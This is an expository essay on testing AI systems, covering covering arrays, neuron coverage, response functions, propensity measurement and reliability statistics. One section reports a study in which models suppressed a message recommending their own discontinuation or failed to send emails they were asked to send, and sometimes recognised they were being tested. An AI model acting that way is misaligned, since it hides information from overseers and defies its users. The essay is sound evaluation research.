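In an ordinary program, a programmer has to write each condition, and few people write rules with nine. A neural network adds up many weighted influences, so nine slight influences could together cause a failure that no two of them would. Suppose the assistant deletes files whenever at least nine of the twelve factors have the value 1. It passes all seven tests above, because none contains more than eight 1s, but it fails in 299 of the 4,096 combinations (7.3 per cent). Only an array of strength nine or more is certain to expose the failure, and such an array has at least 2⁹ = 512 tests.

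*TestifAI* (2026) points out that combinatorial testing assumes that most failures involve few factors. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) collected data that test this assumption. They gave four models questions about photographs. They altered the photographs in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 20 × 20 = 400 joint conditions. They ran every condition for each of 1,500 questions, so they could work out afterwards what any smaller set of these tests would have found.

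The two strongest models, both from the Qwen family, answered 540 and 658 questions correctly both in the original form and under each alteration applied alone. They got 28.7 and 25.8 per cent of those questions wrong under at least one combination of alterations, although fewer than 0.6 per cent of the runs with combined alterations failed. One model correctly answered "Black" when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained misread letters, but answered "Brown" when both alterations were present.

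Wan and Wang then tried pairwise arrays of 25 tests, treating the kind and the strength of each alteration as separate factors. On average, these arrays found 53 and 57 per cent of the questions that had a joint failure in the two models, compared with about 43 and 44 per cent for random choice. Starting with the strongest alterations found 65 and 68 per cent, and starting with the conditions under which other models had most often failed found 80 per cent for both. A pairwise array combines each kind of image alteration with each kind of text alteration only once, at one of 16 combinations of strength. For the questions that an array missed, no two values were enough to cause a failure, so the fourth assumption was false. Both models are small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

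The number of interacting factors also depends on how the tester describes them. If she treats the altered photographs as values of one 20-valued factor and the altered questions as values of another, all of these joint failures involve just two factors. But as Wan and Wang note, covering all pairs then takes the full 400 tests. The interaction rule is therefore partly a claim about how people list factors, and a tester can't use it to choose a strength until she has listed hers.

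Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues had better results with a related design in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*. They changed the order of the answers in multiple-choice questions to see whether GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, would change its choice. Four answers have 24 possible orders, but six orders are enough to put any three of the answers in every possible sequence. Across these six, the model changed its choice at least once on 50 of 234 marketing questions and on 98 per cent of algebra questions. In four subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 alternatives to the original order. The six orders had already revealed 78, 88, 90 and 100 per cent of the questions on which the model changed its choice in the full set of 23.

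The researchers also noticed that the model sometimes changed its answer even when the order stayed the same. Some of the changes were therefore probably random, and 23 tests had more chances than six to catch a random change. Designers of covering arrays usually assume that software is deterministic, so that testing each combination once is enough. If a pair of values makes the file assistant delete files in only 10 per cent of runs, a tester must run each test 29 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a deletion, which turns her seven tests into 203 runs. Turning off random sampling may not completely restore the third assumption. Wan and Wang turned it off, and about 10 per cent of the Qwen models' failures still disappeared when they reran the same conditions.

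### Covering combinations or hunting for failures

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, compared combinatorial tests with an evolutionary search, which uses earlier results to choose new tests. They described each prompt by features such as topic, politeness, slang and spelling errors. With eight features and five values each, testing all 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test. The evolutionary search recombines and alters the features of the prompts that came closest to causing a failure.

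On safety questions, a combinatorial method of strength 4 found about as many failures as random choice. Across the safety tests and two in-car navigation assistants, the search found on average 2.5 times as many failures as the existing methods. About 27 per cent of its safety tests produced an unsafe answer from GPT-5-Chat, and about 80 per cent from the much smaller Mistral 7B. The exact rates are uncertain because another language model judged the answers and made mistakes.

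The search did not always find more kinds of failure than the other methods. Sorokin and colleagues grouped the failures from all the methods into clusters. On Mistral 7B, the search's failures covered 82 per cent of the clusters, compared with 90 per cent for the combinatorial method and 92 per cent for random choice. On GPT-5-Chat, the search covered 98 per cent and the other two methods covered 96 per cent each.

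Covering arrays are still useful because passing one rules out a definite class of failures, as long as the other assumptions hold. A search is the better tool for someone who expects failures and wants to refute the company's promise, but if it finds nothing, nobody can say exactly which failures it has ruled out.

### Between the points of a grid

The second assumption, which is easy to overlook, is that one member of a class stands for the rest. Suppose a tester counts a disk as nearly full above 95 per cent and runs all her nearly full tests at 96. Even if she pairs "nearly full" with every value of every other variable, she won't find a defect that appears only above 98 per cent. Kuhn and colleagues make this assumption when they divide continuous variables into classes, so they call such testing "pseudoexhaustive" rather than exhaustive.

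Smaller classes make the assumption safer, but their number grows quickly. If the tester measures all twelve factors on a scale from 0 to 1 and divides each scale into steps of 0.1, there are 10¹² classes. At a thousand tests per second, testing each class once would take about 32 years.

Even then, she has tested only one point in each cell. To say anything about the points in between, she needs a smoothness bound, which limits how quickly behaviour can change as conditions change. Let p(x) be the chance that the assistant deletes files in condition x. One such bound is

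|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y),

where d(x, y) is the largest difference between x and y on any one factor, and L is a fixed number. If she tests the centre of every cell, no condition is more than 0.05 away from a tested one. The chance of a deletion anywhere is then at most 0.05 × L higher than at the nearest centre. With L = 1 and no chance of a deletion at any centre, she can promise only that the chance is nowhere above 5 per cent. To promise 0.1 per cent she needs steps of 0.002, and therefore 500¹², or about 2.4 × 10³², cells.

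The assistant that starts deleting files at 98 per cent has no such L, because its chance of deletion jumps from 0 to 1. The grid misses this defect because the centre of its top cell is at 95 per cent. Tests can refute a proposed L if two nearby conditions give very different results, but they can't confirm it, just as they couldn't confirm the limit on a finite-state machine's number of states.

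Passing at the extremes does not guarantee passing at milder settings, so testers cannot safely skip the rest of the grid by assuming that a model that copes with a badly blurred photograph will cope with a slightly blurred one. In Wan and Wang's results, among the questions that had also passed all 25 combinations of maximum strength, 14.1 per cent for one Qwen model and 11.4 per cent for the other still failed at some lower strength. This is partly because they generated the errors separately at each strength, so a weaker setting could damage different letters. A value such as "strong typing errors" includes many different misspellings, and they tried one per question.

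### Factors missing from the list

No covering array can make up for a factor the tester forgot. An assistant that waits until the end of the year to delete files will pass an array of any strength if the date is not among the factors and all the tests run before then.

Most coverage designs for language models start from a list that researchers drew up. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and Parejo, 2025) balances unsafe prompts across safety categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) describes how outside testers used ASTRAL, with 14 safety categories, on the model before its release. Balancing the prompts keeps any one category, such as drugs, from dominating the test set, but it does not guarantee coverage of categories missing from the list.

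With agents, testers can draw part of the list from the system's own activity. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) builds a map of an agent's workflow from recorded conversations and uses it to generate tests. The researchers evaluated the method by planting faults in copies of the agents. On average, the tests exposed 28 of 32 agents with faulty prompts and 17 of 29 with faulty tools.

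*FLARE* (2026) applies coverage-guided fuzzing to groups of cooperating agents. A fuzzer generates large numbers of inputs, and this one uses coverage of the agents' behaviour to choose them. The failures it found include 15 cases of an agent departing from its instructions, five of an agent omitting a tool call, four of agents acting out of turn and six of agents exceeding the permitted number of rounds. Three other fuzzers found none of these failures.

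Researchers who plant faults know how many there are, so they can report a detection rate. But they also choose the faults, and those that arise by accident may be harder to find. FLARE found accidental faults, but nobody knows how many it missed.

*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) examines existing safety tests for agents that use tools. The researchers derived rules from published benchmarks, then generated new tests to look for unsafe behaviour that those rules did not cover. As they increased the number of tests from 10 to 100, they found a wider range of unsafe patterns, though each increase added less than the one before. This might mean that few patterns remain to be found, or that the generator had stopped producing new kinds of test. The researchers regard complete coverage as unattainable in practice.

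### Covering the neurons

A tester who distrusts her list of factors could try to cover the system's parts instead. Software engineers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, since a test cannot expose a mistake in a line it doesn't run. In 2017 the tool DeepXplore extended this idea to neural networks. A neuron is a unit that combines numbers from other units and passes on a result. It counts as active if the result exceeds a threshold. Neuron coverage is the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates.

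Tools can raise such scores. *DeepHunter* (2018) generated images that pushed neurons outside their normal range, and raised coverage of those unusual regions from 0.04 to 3.1 per cent in one image classifier. This increase is not evidence that the images exposed more faults.

Most of the evidence suggests that coverage is a poor guide to whether tests find faults. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100 per cent neuron coverage. In its own experiments, tests with full coverage missed unusual behaviour. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compares several coverage measures with the number of faults each test set exposed, and concludes that coverage is "not a good indicator of fault detection".

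In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) confirmed that coverage-driven methods uncover fewer defects than methods that use the network's gradients, which show how small changes to an input affect the output. But retraining networks with gradient-based methods did not remove the defects that coverage-driven tests had found. Coverage-driven tests may therefore find some defects that gradient-based methods leave in place, which is a reason to use both.

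*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) argues that counting neurons as either on or off discards too much information, and proposes a measure based on the joint activity of whole layers. A 2026 critical review disputes parts of that argument, including the paper's first requirement for a good measure.

Like a covering array of strength 1, neuron coverage can miss failures that depend on combinations. If one test activates neuron A and another activates neuron B, both count as covered, even if the network fails only when A and B are active together. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a method called DeepCT covers combinations of neurons but may need a very large amount of computation for large models. A tester can directly choose conditions such as an impatient user and a full disk, but to activate two neurons together she has to find an input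 that does so, and there may not be one.

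## Replacing the list of conditions by a response function

A coverage design selects conditions to try, but a pass in one of them says nothing about the next unless some assumption connects the two. Voudouris and colleagues propose measuring that connection. Instead of recording what a system does in one condition after another, a tester would find out how the chance of a behaviour changes with measured features of the condition. They write this response function as

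p(v | π, θ).

Here v is the behaviour, such as an unauthorized deletion, and p is its probability given the terms to the right of the bar. π stands for the features of the condition that help to cause the behaviour, such as how full the disk is. (Santos-Grueiro uses π for the policy instead.) θ stands for whatever makes this system respond to those features as it does. Testers cannot observe θ directly, so they infer it from behaviour.

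The tester first specifies the system, which may be the bare model or the whole product with its instructions and filters. She then proposes which features of the condition matter and defines a scale for each without looking at the system's results. Finally, she holds the system fixed, varies the features, and runs each condition repeatedly to estimate p. If she set the scales after seeing the results, the reasoning would be circular. For example, if she called a condition "high-pressure" because the assistant deleted files in it, she would learn nothing from finding that the assistant deletes files under high pressure.

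Voudouris and colleagues sketch one capability and one propensity. The capability is success at arithmetic, which might depend on the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The propensity is giving forbidden advice, which might depend on how urgent a request seems and whether anyone appears to be watching. This second example also shows how easily the first steps can go wrong, because they introduce it as a measurement of honesty, yet a system that refused every such request could still lie.

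### Two numbers in place of a list

Suppose a tester rates how much pressure each condition puts on the file assistant to free up space. She uses a fixed rule, based on how full the disk is and how urgently the user writes, that gives a score x from 0 to 10. Let p be the chance that the assistant deletes a file without permission. A common choice of response function is the logistic, which works with the odds, p / (1 − p), and their natural logarithm, called the logit:

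logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4 + 0.5x.

Solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − 0.5x)).

The chance of a deletion is about 2 per cent at x = 0, 12 per cent at x = 4 and 73 per cent at x = 10. Each additional point of pressure multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

In this example, x is the only feature in π, and θ consists of −4 and 0.5, the numbers that describe the assistant. These two numbers give a prediction for every level of pressure, including untested levels, so a finite rule can replace an endless list of conditionals. Twelve two-valued factors have 4,096 combinations, but a logistic function with an intercept and one weight per factor needs only thirteen numbers. It can also describe failures that result from small contributions by many factors, which a covering array of low strength may miss.

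A logistic curve never reaches zero, however, so it can't support the universal reading of the company's promise. Even with no pressure, this assistant deletes files in about one session in 56. The curve can support the proportion reading, but only if someone also specifies how often each level of pressure occurs.

### What an average leaves out

Voudouris and colleagues developed their proposal partly as a criticism of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions that usually yield a single average score. They object that this score depends on the mix of conditions tested as well as on the system. For example, the same file assistant deletes files in about 7 per cent of sessions if half of them have x = 0 and half have x = 4, but in about 43 per cent if half have x = 4 and half have x = 10.

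They compare benchmark scoring to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight things into the cup, including a piece of chocolate, a hand and several marked tubes of unknown liquid, and counts how many react. If five do, the person records the temperature as 62.5 per cent. Hotter tea would tend to score higher, but the score also depends on which objects happened to be available.

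An earlier paper, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024), used similar scores to define the traits of language models. It treated a trait as a score computed from a model's inputs and outputs, such as the percentage of questions it answers truthfully. A model has the trait consistently if the score varies little from one sample of questions to another. This definition avoids speculation about the model's inner states, which fits Ryle's approach, but it ties the trait to a particular distribution of questions. Ward and colleagues warned that the consistency they observed might not carry over to other contexts. They also found that truthfulness stayed steady through a conversation in some settings, but matched the truthfulness of the model's earlier answers in others. A response function for truthfulness would therefore need to include the earlier conversation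 among its features.

Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, samples a small region of conditions where they expect trouble. Provoking bad behaviour this way doesn't show whether the behaviour needs an elaborate provocation or would also appear in ordinary use.

Item response theory, which psychologists use to score exams, looks more promising because it separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of whoever answers it. In its simplest form, the chance that system j succeeds on item i is

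p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_j − b_i))),

where θ_j is the system's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. This is also a logistic function, but its numbers come from a different place. The tester works out x from the disk and the user's message, whereas b_i comes from the results, so an item counts as difficult because many systems failed it. The method doesn't reveal what makes the item difficult, or how difficult a new item will be before any system has tried it.

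Voudouris and colleagues also object that a system's measured ability changes when other systems join or leave the comparison. This objection seems weaker because, if the simple model above fits, changing the set of systems moves the zero point of the scale but not the true gaps between them. Their criticism also applies only to versions of the theory that estimate difficulty from results alone. They exempt versions that calculate it from features of the task, which are response functions of the kind they want.

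### Where the curve goes next

Suppose the tester has only tried levels of pressure from 0 to 4. The formula above fits her results, but so does this one:

logit p = −4 + 0.5x up to x = 4, and −2 from there on.

An assistant might follow the second formula if moderate pressure made it careless but greater pressure had no further effect. At x = 10, its chance of deleting files would be 12 per cent instead of 73. Tests with x between 0 and 4 cannot distinguish the two formulas, however many are run, because the formulas are identical over that range.

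The second curve has a convenient kink exactly where the tests stop, so a tester might dismiss it as contrived. But smooth curves cause almost as much trouble. Take

logit p = −4 + 0.6x − 0.025x².

This curve matches the original at x = 0 and x = 4 and differs from it by at most about 0.6 percentage points in between. At x = 10 it gives 38 per cent. A tester using a single level between 0 and 4 would need well over ten thousand runs to distinguish the two curves reliably.

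Twenty runs at x = 10 would usually be enough to separate all three curves. She should expect about 15 deletions on the original curve, 8 on the smooth rival and 2 on the kinked one. It is therefore much better to test at the extremes than to extrapolate to them, when she can create those conditions. The assumed shape of the curve matters most for conditions she can't create.

### Twelve factors and 23 models

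In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at AISI (2026) fitted logistic functions to 628,653 runs of 23 language models. They built 11 simulated environments in which a model could engage in "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning that it acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. In one, an assistant selects important Slack messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks the assistant to send an email opposing a purchase of computer hardware, and the assistant can fail to send it.

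The researchers varied 12 factors independently of one another. They called six of them strategic, because these would matter to a system that was pursuing goals of its own. Examples are whether people plan to replace the model, whether its goals conflict with theirs, and whether anyone will review its actions. The six non-strategic factors included the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to consult humans when uncertain. The response function was

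logit p = b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂),

where b is a baseline and cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the amount that the setting of factor i adds to it or takes away.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that giving a model an explicit goal, or a goal that conflicted with those of the people around it, changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by a factor of roughly 1.5. Strictly, the factor applies to the odds, so it would raise a rate of 2 per cent to about 3 per cent, but a rate of 50 per cent only to 60 per cent. In 92 per cent of the cases where these two conditions had a clear effect, the effect was in the expected direction. Telling models not to do things that people would disapprove of also made a considerable difference.

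Whether the unsanctioned action would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence that the models were not carefully weighing consequences, although Järviniemi and colleagues note that their clues about this factor were subtler than those about conflicting goals. For most of the 17 models with enough data, strategic factors accounted for between 30 and 70 per cent of what the function explained. The researchers say they don't know whether half should count as a lot.

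They also checked how much the function left unexplained. For a few combinations of model and environment, they ran a random selection of conditions 30 times each to estimate how well the best possible function of the conditions could predict the results. A fuller function, with extra features specific to each environment, achieved about half of that on average, and the function with only 12 factors often achieved much less. In one environment, the model reviewed transcripts of other runs. The researchers believe that the random choice of transcripts, which neither function included, had a large effect.

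Predicting behaviour in a new environment also requires a baseline. When the researchers combined results, they fitted a separate baseline b for each model in each environment, and these baselines can differ greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89 per cent of 3,590 runs in one version of a scenario about a corporate email assistant, but in none of 1,448 runs in another version. Someone who knew the effects of all 12 factors would still have no baseline for a twelfth environment. At best, she could predict that a conflict of goals would multiply the odds of misbehaviour there by about 1.5, without knowing what those odds were.

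The environments were also atypical. In early versions, the researchers usually saw no unsanctioned behaviour, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. This can produce misleading comparisons. Suppose someone adjusts a scenario in which a model is under threat until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehaviour rate will probably fall even if the threat had no effect, because they chose the first version for its unusually high rate. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by trying each modification on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. This makes their comparisons between factors more trustworthy, but the researchers say it remains unclear how well the findings carry over to more natural settings. Some of the models also showed signs of recognising that they were being tested.

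### Too much and too little

In the logistic functions so far, increasing x always pushes p in the same direction. Many propensities don't affect success in this way, since a system can be too cautious as well as too reckless. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore propose a function with an "ideal band". They give each system a single level θ on a scale such as risk aversion, and each test item a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u:

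P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The first σ is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. The number a controls how steeply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the curve so that its highest point is 1.

In one of their examples, a system must choose between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The second option is best because it pays $15 on average, compared with $10 and $5 for the others. A reckless system chooses the chance of $500, and a timid one takes the $10. The researchers set the limits of the band at −3 and 1. With a basic steepness of 1, which they adjust for the width of the band, a system at −1 always succeeds, one at 1 succeeds about 54 per cent of the time, and one at 3 succeeds about 4 per cent of the time. Without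 an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic function for capabilities.

They tested 12 models on four propensities, including "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. They used instructions to push each model to levels from −3 to +3, and the estimated θ usually followed these levels closely, with correlations of 0.9 or more. There were exceptions: one model's correlation for introversion was only 0.12. The method can evidently detect many deliberately induced tendencies.

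Predicting behaviour on other tasks is a harder test. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, using ratings of each question's demands on 18 kinds of ability, and then added ratings for propensities. They scored each classifier by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. On six existing benchmarks, each left out of the training in turn, adding the propensity ratings raised the score by 0.019 on average and improved it for 10 of the 12 models. When the training included other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero.

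These improvements are small, and they come from a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, rather than from the formula with the ideal band. They suggest that propensity ratings contain some useful information but provide little evidence about the shape of the curve.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 28 propensities, from narcissism to respect for tradition. One language model wrote 8,376 test items from the researchers' written scales, and another judged the band for each item without seeing the intended one. The second model matched both limits of the intended band exactly for 30.5 per cent of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent. But the two models worked from the same scales, so they could agree and both be wrong. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth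 about the right bands. They also acknowledge that no list of propensities can be complete, which is the same problem that a list of conditions has.

### Advice on 2,262 dilemmas

Testers would save a great deal of work if they could find θ by asking the system about itself. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) compared 25 language models' descriptions of themselves with the advice they gave. The researchers took statements such as "I am quick to express an opinion" from psychological questionnaires and turned the suitable ones into situational judgment tests. Each test describes a dilemma and offers two courses of action, one of which displays a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. After human checks, 2,262 tests remained. Ten people chose the better action in each test, and each model gave its advice 20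 times.

The models' self-descriptions predicted their advice poorly. Many described themselves as low in impulsiveness but often recommended impulsive actions. Where people largely agreed on what to do, some leading models recommended the opposite in 15 to 20 per cent of the dilemmas. Smaller models did considerably worse.

The share of people who prefer an action is a feature of the dilemma that researchers can measure without consulting the model, as Voudouris and colleagues require, but it does not fully predict what the model will do. When people were split about evenly, a model still gave the same recommendation in more than 90 per cent of its repeated answers, on average. Unless the model favoured the same trait in all of these dilemmas, some other feature must have determined what it recommended in each one, and Taubenfeld and colleagues did not set out to identify that feature.

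### Features nobody measured

Voudouris and colleagues concede that no mature theory specifies which features matter for AI systems, and they regard identifying those features as the main scientific task. They point out that early thermometer makers had mistaken theories of heat but still made progress, because they stated their assumptions and could correct them. This is a good defence of a research programme, but it is less useful to a company that has to decide next month whether to release a system.

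A missing feature can make a precise estimate worthless to a particular customer. Take the assistant that deletes files only from "old" folders on nearly full disks. Suppose the tester records how full the disk is but not the folders' names, and 1 per cent of her test folders have "old" in their names. She will estimate a 1 per cent chance of deletion on disks more than 98 per cent full. But an accountant who labels every archive "old" will lose files every time the disk is that full. Further tests with the same mix of folders would only make the tester's estimate more precise.

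Repeated runs can reveal that the function leaves out a relevant feature. Suppose her function predicts a 1 per cent failure rate for each of a hundred conditions, but one condition fails in all 30 runs and the others never fail. That condition differs from the others in a way she has not recorded. Järviniemi and colleagues found unexplained variation of this kind in their repeated runs. But the check works only if the tests happen to include the missing feature.

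### Conditions nobody may test

Some conditions are too dangerous to create, such as asking a system to design a working biological weapon to see whether it does. Voudouris and colleagues suggest varying the relevant features across harmless tasks that share the dangerous task's structure, and extrapolating from the results. They compare this to how engineers estimate a material's strength without pushing it to catastrophic failure.

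Engineers are better off than the comparison suggests, because they can test samples of a material until they fail. A standard tensile test pulls a sample until it breaks, so engineers don't have to break a bridge if other pieces of the same kind of steel have already been tested. An AI system can't acceptably be tested this way when the failure would itself be a usable design for a weapon. Predicting its behavior on dangerous tasks from harmless ones then depends on whether the two share the features that matter. Voudouris and colleagues call defining such features the primary scientific challenge.

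UK AISI gives a related reason for caution about predicting behaviour in new situations. If models delete more messages when their goals conflict with their operators' goals, they may be pursuing their own goals, or the conflict may just make deletion more salient. Both explanations fit the measured effect, but they can lead to different predictions about other situations. The institute therefore wants researchers to model how AI systems make decisions, as well as how their behaviour varies.

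Shared structure is more plausible for capabilities than for propensities. A model that can reliably plan a twelve-step synthesis of a dye can probably plan a twelve-step synthesis of a poison, because much of the chemistry is the same. Its willingness to do so is harder to infer, because developers train models to treat dangerous requests differently from harmless ones. If the training worked, the model's willingness to help drops sharply where the dangerous requests begin. A tester who asks only about dyes could get the same results whether or not the training worked.

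## What random sampling can support

Random sampling can cover factors that a tester forgot to include in a covering array or didn't measure for a response function. If she draws sessions at random from the conditions in which customers use the file assistant, her sample will include full disks, "old" folders and things she never thought of, roughly as often as customers meet them. She can't be sure that any particular combination will appear, as she could with a covering array, but she can estimate how often the assistant fails even if she doesn't know why it does.

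### Three thousand passes

Let p be the chance that the assistant deletes a file without permission in a randomly drawn session. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the tester runs n sessions and sees no deletions. She wants to know how large p could be before such a clean record would be surprising, and she counts anything with a chance below 5 per cent as surprising. The limit is the value of p for which

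(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes about 3,000 randomly sampled tests without a failure, the result supports the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million takes about 3 million passes.

The formula doesn't depend on whether C contains a thousand conditions or 10¹⁰⁰, which is why sampling can support the proportion reading when direct counting can't. To support a claim that its assistant spares the files in 99.999 per cent of sessions, a company needs about 300,000 passes. One run per session is enough even if the model generates its words at random, because p averages over those random choices. For the same reason, p doesn't show whether the failures are spread evenly or concentrated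 in a few conditions.

The 95 per cent means that an assistant with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000 sessions. It does not mean that the failure rate is 95 per cent likely to be below 1 in 1,000. Even an assistant with a third of that rate, 1 failure in 3,000 sessions, has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least one session and therefore the test. A tester who had planned to allow one failure would need about 4,700 sessions to support the same claim.

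Developers' published results often support less than they seem to. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no instances of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, this supports the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 930. Even a rate of 1 in a million would mean 100 failures a day for a service with 100 million conversations a day. To support the claim that such a service fails less than once a day, a tester would need 300 million runs without a failure.

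### From "rarely" to "never"

A tester might hope that enough passes would eventually support the universal reading as well. To see why they don't, let q be the chance that a random session passes, and suppose that before testing she considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a uniform prior. The probability that n sessions all pass is then the average of qⁿ over all values of q, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability that n + N sessions all pass is 1/(n + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next N sessions all pass, given that the first n did:

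(n + 1) / (n + N + 1).

After 3,000 passes, the chance that the next 3,000 sessions all pass is about even. The chance that the next million all pass is 3,001 / 1,003,001, or 0.3 per cent. However many passes the tester already has, the chance that the next N sessions all pass tends to zero as N grows. To be 95 per cent sure that they will all pass, she needs about 19N passes.

In the systems Carnap favoured in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, a universal law about an infinite domain also has a probability of zero after any finite number of favourable cases. He thought this did little harm, because an engineer who relies on a law of physics needs it to hold only for the bridge she is building. With N = 1, the formula gives a probability of 99.97 per cent that the next session passes. This may be enough for a customer with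 one folder to tidy, but not for a company that will run millions of sessions.

The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka thought that a theory of evidence should let people become confident in laws. In the 1960s he developed systems that first divide the probability among claims about which kinds of thing exist at all. If sessions can only pass or fail, there are three such claims: all pass, all fail, or there are some of each. Suppose each starts with a probability of 1/3, with a uniform prior for q in the mixed case. After n passes, the probability that all sessions pass is

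(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3 · 1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1) / (n + 2).

After 3,000 passes, that is 99.97 per cent. Hintikka also included a parameter that makes his system more cautious. Setting it to infinity gives Carnap's result.

The same 3,000 passes therefore give the claim that the AI never fails a probability of zero in Carnap's system and almost one in Hintikka's. The difference comes entirely from the probability each system assigns to that claim before the first test. If the tester starts by giving it one chance in a million and spreads the rest uniformly over the possible failure rates, 3,000 passes raise it only to about 0.3 per cent.

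There is good reason to start with a low probability that an assistant built on a language model will never delete anything. The model assigns some probability to nearly every token at each step, so a delete command usually has a small chance of appearing unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens. A higher starting probability is reasonable if the operating system blocks the assistant's delete commands, but the reason is how the company built the product, not its test results.

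### A million years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour. The requirement excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that software should not escape numerical requirements when the rest of the system has to meet them. They then asked whether anyone could show that software met such a requirement. For an observer who starts out ignorant, they derived the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours:

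t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The uniform-prior formula works the same way with hours in place of sessions. A program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again, so an even chance of a further billion hours requires a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Less testing is enough only if the observer starts with strong beliefs about the program's reliability. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in the million hours before testing.

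They found little evidence that could justify such beliefs. A company's record gives only limited support. If its method has produced a good enough system in ten projects out of ten, a uniform prior gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of being good enough, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that it won't be. This calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and nobody has a way to measure similarity for software.

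The NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached much the same conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait about 114 years.

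Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which predict a program's future failure rate from the improvement that earlier bug fixes produced. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to below 0.1 per cent over six stages of repair. Extending the trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each successive bug takes longer to find and fixing it removes less of the risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

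*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies the calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, an 80 per cent chance of showing this would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the fleet could support a claim about injuries after two months of driving without causing any.

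Developers of language models can test faster than this because they can run thousands of copies of a model in parallel, and a session that takes a customer an hour may take a simulated customer a minute. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing would take only 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each input could be tested in a tenth of a second. But they also pointed out that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. A large AI company can afford to run three million sessions, but it may not be able to afford a careful judgment of whether the user gave permission in each one.

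### Failures too rare to sample

A sample of n sessions gives almost no information about failure rates far below 1/n. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the tester will almost certainly count zero failures whether the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. But a language model computes a probability for every token it might write, so a developer can calculate the chance of a particular bad reply without waiting for the model to produce it.

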